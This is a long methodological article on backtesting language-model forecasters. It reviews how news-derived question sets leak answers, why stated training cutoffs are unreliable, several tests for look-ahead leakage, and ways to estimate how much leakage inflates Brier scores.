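Prediction markets supply too few good questions, so some researchers have language models write questions from news articles. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) used this method in *Are LLMs Prescient?* to build Daily Oracle, a dataset of 31,510 questions. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they picked six articles, three at random and three on prominent topics. A model discarded articles that reported no new event. For each remaining article, a stronger model wrote two yes-or-no questions and two with four options, worded as if the article had not yet appeared. Another check scored each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including whether anyone could have answered it before publication, and kept those with at least 13 points out of 14.

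These checks apply to one question at a time, so they can't correct a bias in what the news covers. Journalists report what happens and rarely mention the many more things that don't. One Daily Oracle question asks whether, in early November 2024, someone will discover a body in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street. The answer is yes. Nobody would have asked this in October, and a sensible forecaster who was asked would have put the chance near zero. But anyone who guesses that the question comes from a news story can infer that the details are there because the event happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are this specific, though they call the judgment subjective. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) collected 734 questions about newsworthy events that people had asked in advance on forecasting sites and prediction markets,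 and only 15% resolved yes.

Questions written from later news also omit some that people would have asked earlier. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that shuts down in early 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. After the shutdown, journalists write less about the company, so a model that writes questions from 2025 articles is unlikely to produce this one. The backtest therefore lacks some of the surprises a live forecaster would have faced.

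### Why reversed questions are only a partial repair

Daily Oracle has a partial safeguard. For each article, Dai and colleagues told the model to write one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". An earlier dataset by Paleka and others similarly includes altered versions of its questions that resolve the opposite way. In both datasets, a forecaster gains nothing by always answering "yes".

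However, the wording can still reveal the answer. One of the "no" questions is whether the key prosecution witness in a New York trial in April 2024 will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". The odd phrase suggests that the writer knew the witness was Cohen and reversed that fact. A reversed question also keeps the excessive detail of the original, so it is no closer to what someone would have asked beforehand.

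Paleka and colleagues tested how much such clues reveal by training DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on some of the questions and testing it on later ones. The model had no access to news articles or to the outcomes of the test questions. The researchers balanced the answers so that always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be right half the time, but DeBERTa was right on over 80% of the yes-or-no questions. It also reached up to 80% on the four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. When the researchers rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy on the four-option questions fell to 55%. The same method reached only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from the prediction market Manifold.

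The 80% doesn't measure how much any published score was inflated. DeBERTa learned the clues from many questions with known answers, while a chatbot usually sees each question without such training. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that removing the flaws would lower language models' reported performance. The danger is greater for a model trained to forecast on questions like these, because it could learn the same clues and appear to have learned to predict events.

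*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a newer method in which a model writes short-answer questions. This removes the clues found in wrong options and awkward negations. But a question such as "Who will replace the central bank's governor by March?" still reveals that the governor is leaving. Researchers could avoid this by writing questions only from articles published before the forecast date and using later articles only to determine the answers. Many of these questions would be dull, because usually nothing notable happens after the forecast date.

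### What a stated cutoff leaves out

A well-chosen question is useless if the model learned its answer in training. Researchers often try to rule this out by comparing the question's date with the developer's stated cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), for example, includes 827 questions that resolve after the cutoffs of all the models it tests, and calls leakage through the weights "impossible" for these questions. But Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, not as a guarantee for tests.

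A model's cutoff date may also cover only part of its training. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous collection of text, then tune it with example conversations and people's ratings of its answers. This later material can mention newer events. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* gives October 2023 as the end of the pre-training data, but a January 2025 release note, quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025), gives November 2023 as GPT-4o's previous cutoff.

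Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added an instruction stating that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 in San Francisco. The meeting had not been officially announced until November 8.

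The researchers caution that this doesn't prove leakage. In October the press was already discussing a possible November visit, so the model could have guessed the most likely date. A better test would use an unexpected event, such as the firing of OpenAI's chief executive on November 17. But the example does show that a model's first denial is weak evidence that it doesn't know, since one sentence changed its answer.

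Newer facts can also enter through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat service adds to each conversation. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts don't apply to the programming interface (API), so researchers can avoid this leak by testing through it.

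### Measuring where the training data ends

One way to check a stated cutoff is to see which versions of a text a model predicts best. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token after reading those before it. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, they averaged the perplexity over each month's versions and called the month with the lowest average the model's effective cutoff.

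Three models trained on a dataset called the Pile had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia text of March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. But RedPajama's was around mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023, because web pages collected in a given year include many old copies of articles, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences.

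A backtester can't safely assume that a model's knowledge ends at this effective cutoff, because the cutoff only identifies the version that the model predicts best. RedPajama's training data, for example, also included the 2023 version. The method also requires the probability of every token, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) required only the models' answers. A model drafted about 8,400 questions from news articles of 2021 to 2025, and the researchers selected 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as when an actor unexpectedly died. The model that had drafted the questions also graded each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical method to look for dates when the average grade changed abruptly.

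| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff given by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021 and April 2022 |

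When the measured drop comes before the stated cutoff, as with gpt-oss-120b, a cautious researcher loses only some usable questions. The last row is more worrying, because GPT-3.5 Turbo still had some information about events up to seven months after its stated cutoff.

The agreement for GPT-4o is less reassuring because the model refused to answer 99% of the questions about events after October 2023, so the drop may show only where it had learned to refuse. The same version gave the Biden–Xi answer. The estimated cutoff also depends on the type of question. For Llama-3.3-70B, the last drop on these news questions came in September 2023, but Qian and colleagues, using exact economic figures, placed the end of its knowledge in mid-2021.

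### Why knowledge fades

Claude Sonnet 4's average grade fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that drops like these may reflect separate stages of training. But in their results, the grades of eleven models from nine developers first fell in the second half of February 2023. A shared cause seems more likely, such as harder questions from then on or less web text about later events.

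A gradual decline is likely anyway, because training data contains relatively little about the last months it covers. The old copies that Cheng and colleagues found shift the data further towards earlier years.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this decline in *FinCutBench* with 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's accuracy with a line that starts flat at a high level, falls steadily, then stays flat at a low level. To check that the later questions weren't simply harder, they tested four older models on them, and accuracy stayed generally close to the 25% expected from guessing. The table gives the first month at the low level, with the range that contained 90% of the estimates when they resampled the questions.

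| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Range | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 | July 9, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 | October 7, 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 | October 15, 2025 |

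Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. GPT-6 Astra's training data apparently included some facts from May, after its stated cutoff. The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff is wrong is weaker, because the early end of its estimated range would fit that date.

Anthropic calls Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge reliable up to February 2025 but says its training data runs to July. Accuracy fell from 37.0% in January to 27.2% in February, which is hardly better than guessing. The last five months of data therefore had little effect on accuracy in this test, but the model may still know the major events of that spring, so a backtest should start from the July date.

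### The release date as a safety margin

Since stated cutoffs can be too early, some researchers leave a gap after them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts only questions that resolve more than 30 days after the cutoff. A 30-day gap would be too short for GPT-5.6 Sol if the June estimate is right. Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months.

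The release date gives a firmer limit, because a model can't contain information about events after its release. This holds as long as the weights stay the same, which is certain for a downloaded copy. For a model on a company's servers, the researcher needs the release date of the exact version. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with new feature and new GPT-4o model* describes an update that extended GPT-4o's knowledge to June 2024, a month after OpenAI first released a model under that name.

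This margin leaves fewer events to test on. For GPT-6 Astra, it excludes the four months between the stated cutoff and the release, so a backtest run in early December 2026 has only three months of events left. Its forecasts can look at most three months ahead, and Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones. Including questions with later deadlines would provide more questions, but only those that resolved early have answers.

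## Tests that detect later knowledge in a forecast

Three months of events is too little for most research, so many backtests still use questions whose outcomes the model may know. Researchers then need to test whether that knowledge affected the forecasts. Machine learning has standard tests for contamination, a related problem in which a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, but these tests work poorly for backtests.

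### Why contamination tests fit badly

The simplest contamination test searches the training data for the text of each question. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most companies keep their training data private. The test's main weakness is that it misses outcomes the model learned from other text. If someone writes a new question today about who won the 2022 World Cup, a current model will still answer Argentina. A match can also be a false alarm, because the training data may include a forecasting site's page that was saved while the question was open and so doesn't contain the answer. Rewording the questions to see whether the score drops has a similar weakness, since a model trained on reports of the event may answer correctly whatever the wording.

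Membership inference uses a model's word probabilities to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that forecast series of numbers, instead relies on developers to report any overlap between their training data and the benchmark. The paper's stated reason is that automatic detection is still an open research problem, and is even harder for numbers than for text.

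Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) at first used membership inference in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* to study predictions of share prices from news headlines. They measured how familiar a headline was to a model by averaging the probabilities of the 20% of its tokens that the model rated least likely. A model trained on a text should assign higher probabilities to even its unusual words. In earlier experiments by other researchers, this measure ranked a text from the training data above an unseen one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

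Even a perfect score would show only that the model was trained on the headline. Gao and colleagues had to assume that it was probably also trained on reports of what happened next. This assumption is reasonable for financial news, because reports of an event and of the market's reaction appear within days of each other, but it makes no sense for a question that a researcher wrote last week. In a June 2026 version of their paper, they dropped this measure and asked the model about the outcome directly.

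### Lookahead Propensity

The new version uses two separate prompts for each headline. One headline, from July 28, 2020, was "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". The news prompt gives the headline and asks whether it is good, neutral or bad for Kodak's share price, which becomes a signal of +1, 0 or −1. The recall prompt leaves out the news. It asks only whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on July 29, and allows the answer "unknown". The recall prompt offers nothing to reason from, so a confident answer presumably comes from memory. Gao and colleagues define Lookahead Propensity, or LAP, as the probability the model gives to the two definite answers:

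LAP = P(up) + P(down)

They then test whether the signal predicts the next day's return better when LAP is high:

return = *φ* × signal + *η* × LAP + *δ* × (signal × LAP) + company and date effects

The company and date effects account for differences in average returns between companies and between days. The coefficient *φ* is the signal's predictive power when the model reports no recall, and *δ* is the extra power when it reports recall with full confidence. A positive *δ* indicates leakage, because skill at reading headlines should not depend on remembering the next day's price.

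For Llama-3.3-70B and 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, *φ* was 0.141 and *δ* was 0.162. Moving from "neutral" to "good" therefore predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model used roughly 107,000 earnings-call transcripts to predict companies' investment spending two quarters later. A one-step increase in the signal predicted spending higher by 0.53% of the company's assets when LAP was 0 and by 1.05% when it was 1. But LAP averaged only 0.03 in that data, so memory can have affected few of the forecasts.

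Part of *δ* may come from one unusual year rather than from leakage. In the headline data, LAP averaged about 0.88 in 2020, compared with 0.41 over the whole period, and share prices may have reacted more strongly to news in that first year of the pandemic. The date effects remove a day's average return, but not a stronger reaction to that day's news.

As a check, Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. LAP fell to a few millionths, and *δ* was no longer significant. They take this as confirmation, but an effect of LAP is hard to detect when LAP barely varies. In the investment data, the model's slight leanings towards "up" or "down" in the recall prompt still predicted spending in 2024, which it could not have remembered. These leanings may have reflected general expectations about which companies tend to invest more, in which case the recall prompt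 measures something besides memory.

The test can also miss leakage. LAP depends on whether the model reports that it remembers an outcome, and in Qian and colleagues' tests GPT-5 often picked the right share price without reporting that it knew it. Such a model could have a low LAP for prices it remembers. If a model remembers every outcome equally well, LAP will be high for all of them, and there will be no low-LAP cases for comparison.

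### One growth figure, two dates

In *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from Russia's central bank, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) give a model the same economic figures under two different dates and check whether its forecast changes, instead of asking the model what it remembers. One of their tests concerned the US growth figure for the first quarter of 2021, and its prompts contained the following information.

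| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not use any knowledge" from after | May 15, 2018 | May 15, 2018 |
| Today's date | May 15, 2021 | February 15, 2030 |
| Economic growth over the past year | 0.4% (first quarter of 2021) | 0.4% (fourth quarter of 2029) |
| Inflation over the past year | 4.2% (April 2021) | 4.2% (January 2030) |
| Lower bound of the central bank's interest rate | 0% | 0% |
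| What to forecast | Growth one year later | Growth one year later |

If the model ignored everything after May 2018, both dates would lie in an unknown future, and with the same figures to work from, it should make the same forecasts for each. A model's answers vary from run to run, so Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts for each date and compared the two distributions. Suppose 70 of the fake-date forecasts and 20 of the real-date forecasts are at or below 2%. The distributions then differ by 0.5 at 2%. The largest such difference at any growth rate is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To see whether chance could explain the difference they found, they shuffled the 200 forecasts into two random groups 10,000 times and counted how often the statistic was at least as large.

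All three models in the study (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) forecast higher growth with the real date. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the answers and found that the models had recognized the recovery from the pandemic. Kimi-K2 often used this knowledge openly, while Qwen3 mostly mentioned the recovery as information it wasn't allowed to use.

So the models did not keep to the 2018 cutoff. But every forecaster in May 2021 knew about the pandemic, so a positive result in this test doesn't prove that a model used information from after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev treat it as indirect evidence, since a model that can't keep to one cutoff probably can't keep to another.

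### Look-ahead bias and context bias

They set the cutoff three years before the real date to separate look-ahead bias from what they call context bias. Besides the three figures in the prompt, a model in a backtest has a great deal of information about the economy of the time, such as what politicians were saying and how the pandemic was developing. It will have much less information about the present in live forecasting, long after its training data ends. Its live forecasts could then be worse than its backtest suggested, even if it used no later facts in that test.

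Their other test moves the cutoff to the real forecast date, May 15, 2021, in both prompts. The model may now use information about the pandemic, so the forecasts can differ because of context alone. If a model passes the test with the three-year gap and fails this one, Eliseev and Seleznev conclude that it has context bias. If it fails both, they can conclude only that it has at least one of the two biases.

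All three models failed both tests, so the method has not yet separated the biases. Eliseev and Seleznev asked for forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates on 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. With 80 comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so they multiplied the smallest p-value by 80. For the test with the three-year gap, the corrected p-value was at most 0.008 for every model and variable. A model can fail by this rule because of a large difference on one date, but the forecasts differed clearly on many dates, especially around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

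DeepSeek-V3.1 often predicted a recession in its answers for November 2008 and justified this with the figures in the prompt, such as the very low interest rate. But when the same figures were dated 2030, it put more emphasis on the risk of inflation, so the date had evidently affected its judgment. This method therefore detected an effect that checking the claims in the model's explanation one by one would probably have missed. Few of the sampled answers openly used later facts, though in one forecast dated August 15, 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

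A model can fail these tests without using later knowledge. Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the month even when all the dates were in the future, although this effect was too small to explain most of the differences. The tests can also miss later knowledge that a model does use. Growth of 0.4%, inflation of 4.2% and an interest rate of zero may be enough to identify the spring of 2021, whatever date the prompt gives. The model might then use the same later knowledge in both forecasts, and the difference between them would disappear.

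### Does the model recognize the period anyway?

In HindsightBench, Jia shows the model a month's economic data without a date and asks which month it comes from. If the model can identify the month, removing the date from a prompt doesn't prevent it from using memorized information about the period. In a separate recall test, Jia gives the model only the date and asks which way the market moved. Jia repeats this question 20 times for each month, so the test works even for models whose probabilities aren't available.

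Jia also uses these answers to date the end of a model's memory for this task, taking the last month in which the recall measure is above 0.1. The dates spanned 22 months across the companies tested, and some were up to eight months earlier than the companies' stated cutoffs. Jia reports no date for three small models because their recall was no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B named the right direction for 50% of the months, compared with 68% for the 70B version.

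Stating the date should no longer make a model more pessimistic when that date falls after the model's memory ends, because the model has no memories of that period to recall. Jia uses the months after this point as a control. If the date still has an effect there, something other than memory must be causing it. Each model needs its own control period, because one model may have read about a month that another has not.

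Jia's main sign of hindsight is a change in pessimism when the prompt states a date. This change can also come from legitimate knowledge of the period, but unlike LAP, it can reveal memories that make forecasts worse. Jia also tested whether stronger recall went with more accurate predictions, as Gao and colleagues assume, and found that the relationship depended on the model.

The method costs only about $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model, but the results are sensitive to technical details. When Jia ran the same model at a different numerical precision, the estimated effect of the date changed too much to count as the same result. A researcher therefore has to test the model in exactly the form used for the backtest.

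### Errors that lean towards the future

Since accuracy can also come from skill, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a study from the US Federal Reserve, look at mistakes instead. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for US growth in each quarter and told it not to use data about later quarters. Then they calculated two quantities:

error = published growth − the model's estimate

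surprise = next quarter's growth − what professional forecasters had expected for it

If the model follows the instruction, its error should be unrelated to next quarter's surprise. But if its memory blends neighbouring quarters, an unexpectedly strong next quarter will raise its estimate for the current one and make the error more negative. A negative relationship between the error and the surprise therefore indicates leakage.

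A simple comparison showed no such relationship. The relationship appeared when Crane and colleagues allowed for growth in the current and two previous quarters, and for the growth that forecasters expected next. Each percentage point of surprise raised the model's estimate by 0.27 points for 1960 to 1989, and by 0.16 points for 1990 to 2024 without 2020. The relationship was not significant over the whole period with 2020 included. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends so much on these choices. The test also assumes that professional forecasts are nearly as good as possible. If they aren't, a model could have anticipated some of the "surprise" without later knowledge.

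The evidence on revisions is clearer. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of growth and later revise it, sometimes by a lot. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first estimate, the model's answers for 1980 to 2019 best matched a mixture of 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. A forecaster at the time would have had only the first estimate. Later information can therefore affect a model's answer even when the model is only describing the state of the economy in a given period.

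A model may even be wrong about what had been published by a given date. Crane and colleagues told a model to imagine that it was 5 p.m. on a certain day and asked for the latest month of data available for each of 13 economic indicators. They did this over 60 weeks from January 2014. On 20% of the days, most of the model's answers for at least one indicator named figures that had not yet come out. It also often named old figures when newer ones were available. Telling it to be less cautious improved its answers for construction spending but made it more likely to name inflation figures too early. A model that misdates releases can't reliably follow an instruction to use only what was public on a given day.

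This test checks the model's memory of figures, not its forecasts. A researcher can put the correct first estimates in the prompt, as Eliseev and Seleznev did, and the model may then rely less on its blurred memory, but the test would still not show whether the forecast used the outcome.

### What a fall in trading returns proves

Another test has a model trade on past prices and checks whether its profits disappear after its training cutoff. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) had models manage a portfolio of five large technology stocks, with new decisions each month. One test period, April to September 2021, falls inside the training data of the ordinary models. Benhenda treats the other, July to December 2024, as after their cutoffs. Simply holding the five stocks earned about 25% in each period. Benhenda subtracts this from each strategy's return to get its *alpha*, and treats a fall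 in alpha from the first period to the second as a sign of look-ahead bias. The table shows alpha in percentage points.

| Strategy | Alpha in 2021 | Alpha in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Buying the stocks that did worst recently | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
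| Following price trends with moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |

The three ordinary models' results fell sharply, but random trading, which cannot benefit from remembering what happened, also fell by 10 points. One of the simple rules fell by 11 points and another rose by 10. The two periods had the same overall return but evidently differed in ways that affected trading results. With only five stocks and two half-years, a fall of 15 points could be partly or even mostly luck.

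DeepSeek 3.2, the model with the largest fall, is a particularly doubtful case. Benhenda gives its cutoff as July 2024, the month in which the second period begins, and Qian and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge of economic facts extended up to the third quarter of that year. Its training data may therefore have covered about half of the period that was supposed to fall after its cutoff.

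Pitinf-Large is a better comparison than the trading rules because it used the same trading software in the same markets. It is one of three commercial models built without information from after January 2020, and none of the three had a lower alpha in the second period than in the first. This makes leakage a more plausible explanation for the ordinary models' results. However, passing this test does not prove skill. The smallest Pitinf model passed with an alpha close to zero in both periods, as would a model that bought all five stocks and never traded again.

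Changing markets can also hide leakage. In the headline study, Llama-3.3-70B's signal predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in 2012 to 2023. A researcher who compared only those two periods would have seen no drop in predictive strength, even though LAP suggested that memory had helped in the earlier period.

### From detecting leakage to measuring it

A researcher who detects leakage still doesn't know how much it improved the score. Gao and colleagues show why with a simple model of a contaminated forecast:

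forecast = honest forecast + *γ* × *L* × surprise

Here the surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, *L* is how much of the outcome the model has memorized, and *γ* is how much of that memory gets into the forecast. *L* and *γ* both lie between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is (1 − *γL*)² times what it would have been without leakage. For a fully memorized outcome, *L* is 1, so the error falls by 19% if *γ* is 0.1 and by 75% if *γ* is 0.5. The LAP test can show that *γ* is above zero but can't distinguish between these two cases. Even a small effect can be statistically significant with 91,357 headlines, while a large one might not be in a backtest with 100 questions.

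The fake-date tests and HindsightBench also can't show how much leakage inflated a score. They measure how far a forecast moves, but the effect of that move on the score depends on the outcome. Moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 improves its Brier score by 0.09 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.11 if it doesn't. To measure the inflation, a researcher needs an estimate of what the same model would have scored without the later knowledge.

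## Measuring how much leakage inflates a score

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate how much leakage inflates a score, and explain why the usual check can't provide this estimate. In that check, researchers compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later questions, and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. Benhenda's trading test is one version of this check.

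### A drop without leakage

A backtest score reflects skill, leakage and *recency*, which is the extra information a model legitimately has about periods close to its training cutoff. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2025 and includes which bills were pending that month and who was leading in the polls. This information helps with a question about January 2026, but much less with one about July. The model's forecasts therefore get worse for later events even if its training data contains none of the outcomes.

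Recency and leakage are hard to tell apart because both depend on the distance from the cutoff. On the daily news questions that Dai and colleagues collected, the accuracy of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B declined gradually in the months before each model's cutoff and more steeply later. The models may have run out of outcomes to remember, or their background knowledge may have been going out of date.

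To see what recency can do alone, Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that regularly adds new questions about future events. Since some periods are harder to forecast than others, they compared each forecast *p* with the crowd forecast *c*, recorded before the question resolved:

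score = (*c* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

A score above zero means the model beat the crowd. Zhang and Stadie split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.044 to 0.061 higher on the earlier half, which is more than chance would explain. The usual check would have flagged all four for leakage, although none should have been able to remember any of the outcomes.

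The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed with a difference of 0.017, but its late cutoff left only questions from March to July 2026 for the test. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on only those months, the differences ranged from 0.001 to 0.017 and none was significant. GPT-5.5's difference fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The length of the test period therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model.

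All this assumes that the stated cutoffs are right. Zhang and Stadie argue that the shrinking differences support the dates, but a later cutoff could produce the same pattern. If GPT-5.5's training data had run two months past its stated cutoff of December 1, 2025, the outcomes it remembered would be from January, and the shorter test period would have excluded them too. GPT-5 is a safer example, because Qian and colleagues found that its memory for economic figures ended in the same quarter as its stated cutoff.

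### Why more questions don't help

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones. Leakage can't affect the later score, if leakage means remembering an outcome. But the earlier score fits several explanations:

| Explanation | Score before the cutoff without leakage | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Recency explains the whole difference | 0.12 | 0 |
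| Leakage explains the whole difference | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| The model knew less about the earlier period, and leakage hid this | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The forecasts and outcomes are identical in all three cases. The inflation is the score the model would have had without leakage minus the score it got, and only the score it got is observable. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions about recency, the inflation can be anything from zero to 1 minus the measured score. The measured score here is 0.12, so the inflation could be as high as 0.88. More questions would make the measured score more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

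The upper end is absurd because it would require a model that is certain and wrong on every question. But even if we assume the model would have done no worse than always answering 0.5, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.13. The top of that range is larger than the 0.08 gap between always answering 0.5 and the best model that Wang and colleagues tested. The argument resembles the proof by Lopez-Lira and colleagues that an answer given under an instruction doesn't reveal what an ignorant model would have said. Zhang and Stadie extend it to average scores and add recency.

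The usual check can also miss leakage, so scores that stay level don't prove that a backtest is clean. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 1,643 questions that a model had written from mathematics and physics papers. The models scored about 2 percentage points higher on papers from after their cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On papers from an earlier study, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points.

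So a model may have seen the source and still get a level score, because the wording of the question kept it from using what it had seen. In that case the score isn't inflated. A researcher who looks only at the scores can't distinguish this case from leakage that happens to cancel out some other change.

### Half a memory gives most of the gain

Even a weak memory of the outcome can improve a forecast a good deal. Zhang and Stadie describe the forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast *h*, which uses only legitimate knowledge, and the outcome *y*:

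*p* = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *y*

The weight *w* runs from 0, for no leakage, to 1, for full recall. If the forecast without leakage is 0.4 and the event happens, *w* = 0.5 raises the forecast to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The Brier score falls from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.3² = 0.09. Full recall would have reduced it to 0, so *w* = 0.5 gives 75% of the possible improvement.

To get the general formula, subtract *y* from both sides of the equation. The remaining error is *p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*). If *b*₀ = (*h* − *y*)² is the honest Brier score, the new score is (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀, and leakage has improved the score by

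inflation = *b*₀ − (1 − *w*)² *b*₀ = *b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*)

The table applies this to the same question.

| Weight *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

The Brier score squares the error, so a forecast's first steps towards the outcome improve the score most. Gao and colleagues' formula for contaminated forecasts gives the same shares, with the product *γL* in place of *w*.

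Because of the factor *b*₀, leakage helps most when the outcome was a surprise. Suppose a model half remembers 20 of the 100 outcomes in a backtest. If its honest forecast for each of the 20 was 0.8 and the event happened, *b*₀ is 0.04 and the average score improves by only 0.006. If the honest forecast was 0.3 and the event happened, *b*₀ is 0.49 and the average improves by 0.074. The share of remembered outcomes is 20% in both cases, so that share alone doesn't determine how much the score is inflated.

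The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast towards the truth. It doesn't account for garbled memories or for models that overcorrect for what they remember.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

The first way to measure inflation is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolve shortly before and shortly after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie use this method, which economists call regression discontinuity, and attribute a sudden drop in scores to leakage. Their reasoning is that legitimate knowledge fades gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If a model's training data ends on December 31, it probably knows about as much background for a question that resolves on December 30 as for one that resolves on January 2, but it could have read the answer to only the December question.

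The method needs a cutoff date accurate to within about a month, and it assumes that nothing else that affects scores, such as the mix of questions, changes abruptly on that date. It can easily underestimate leakage, because memory may fade over several months, as Claude Haiku 5.5's did in the FinCutBench tests. Such a gradual decline may leave hardly any jump at the cutoff, even if the model remembers most outcomes from two years earlier.

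Some questions are also nearly decided before they resolve. If the polls before an election are decisive and were in the model's training data, the model will do well even if the vote takes place after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie count this as recency. But if those polls came out after the forecast date, the model is still using information from after that date, and the jump doesn't capture it.

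The size of the jump measures inflation only for questions that resolved near the cutoff. To correct a whole backtest, a researcher has to assume how the score without leakage would have changed further back in time. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used.

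### Comparing with a clean model

The second method uses another model, with a training cutoff before all the questions, to estimate recency. Here are some made-up Brier scores:

| Model | Before the audited model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Clean model | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The clean model can't remember any of the outcomes, so its change of 0.03 reflects recency. If the audited model has the same recency, the remaining 0.05 is leakage:

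inflation = change in the audited model − change in the clean model

The corrected score for the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Unlike the jump, it estimates the average inflation over all questions from before the cutoff, provided the researcher weights the questions so that both periods have the same mix.

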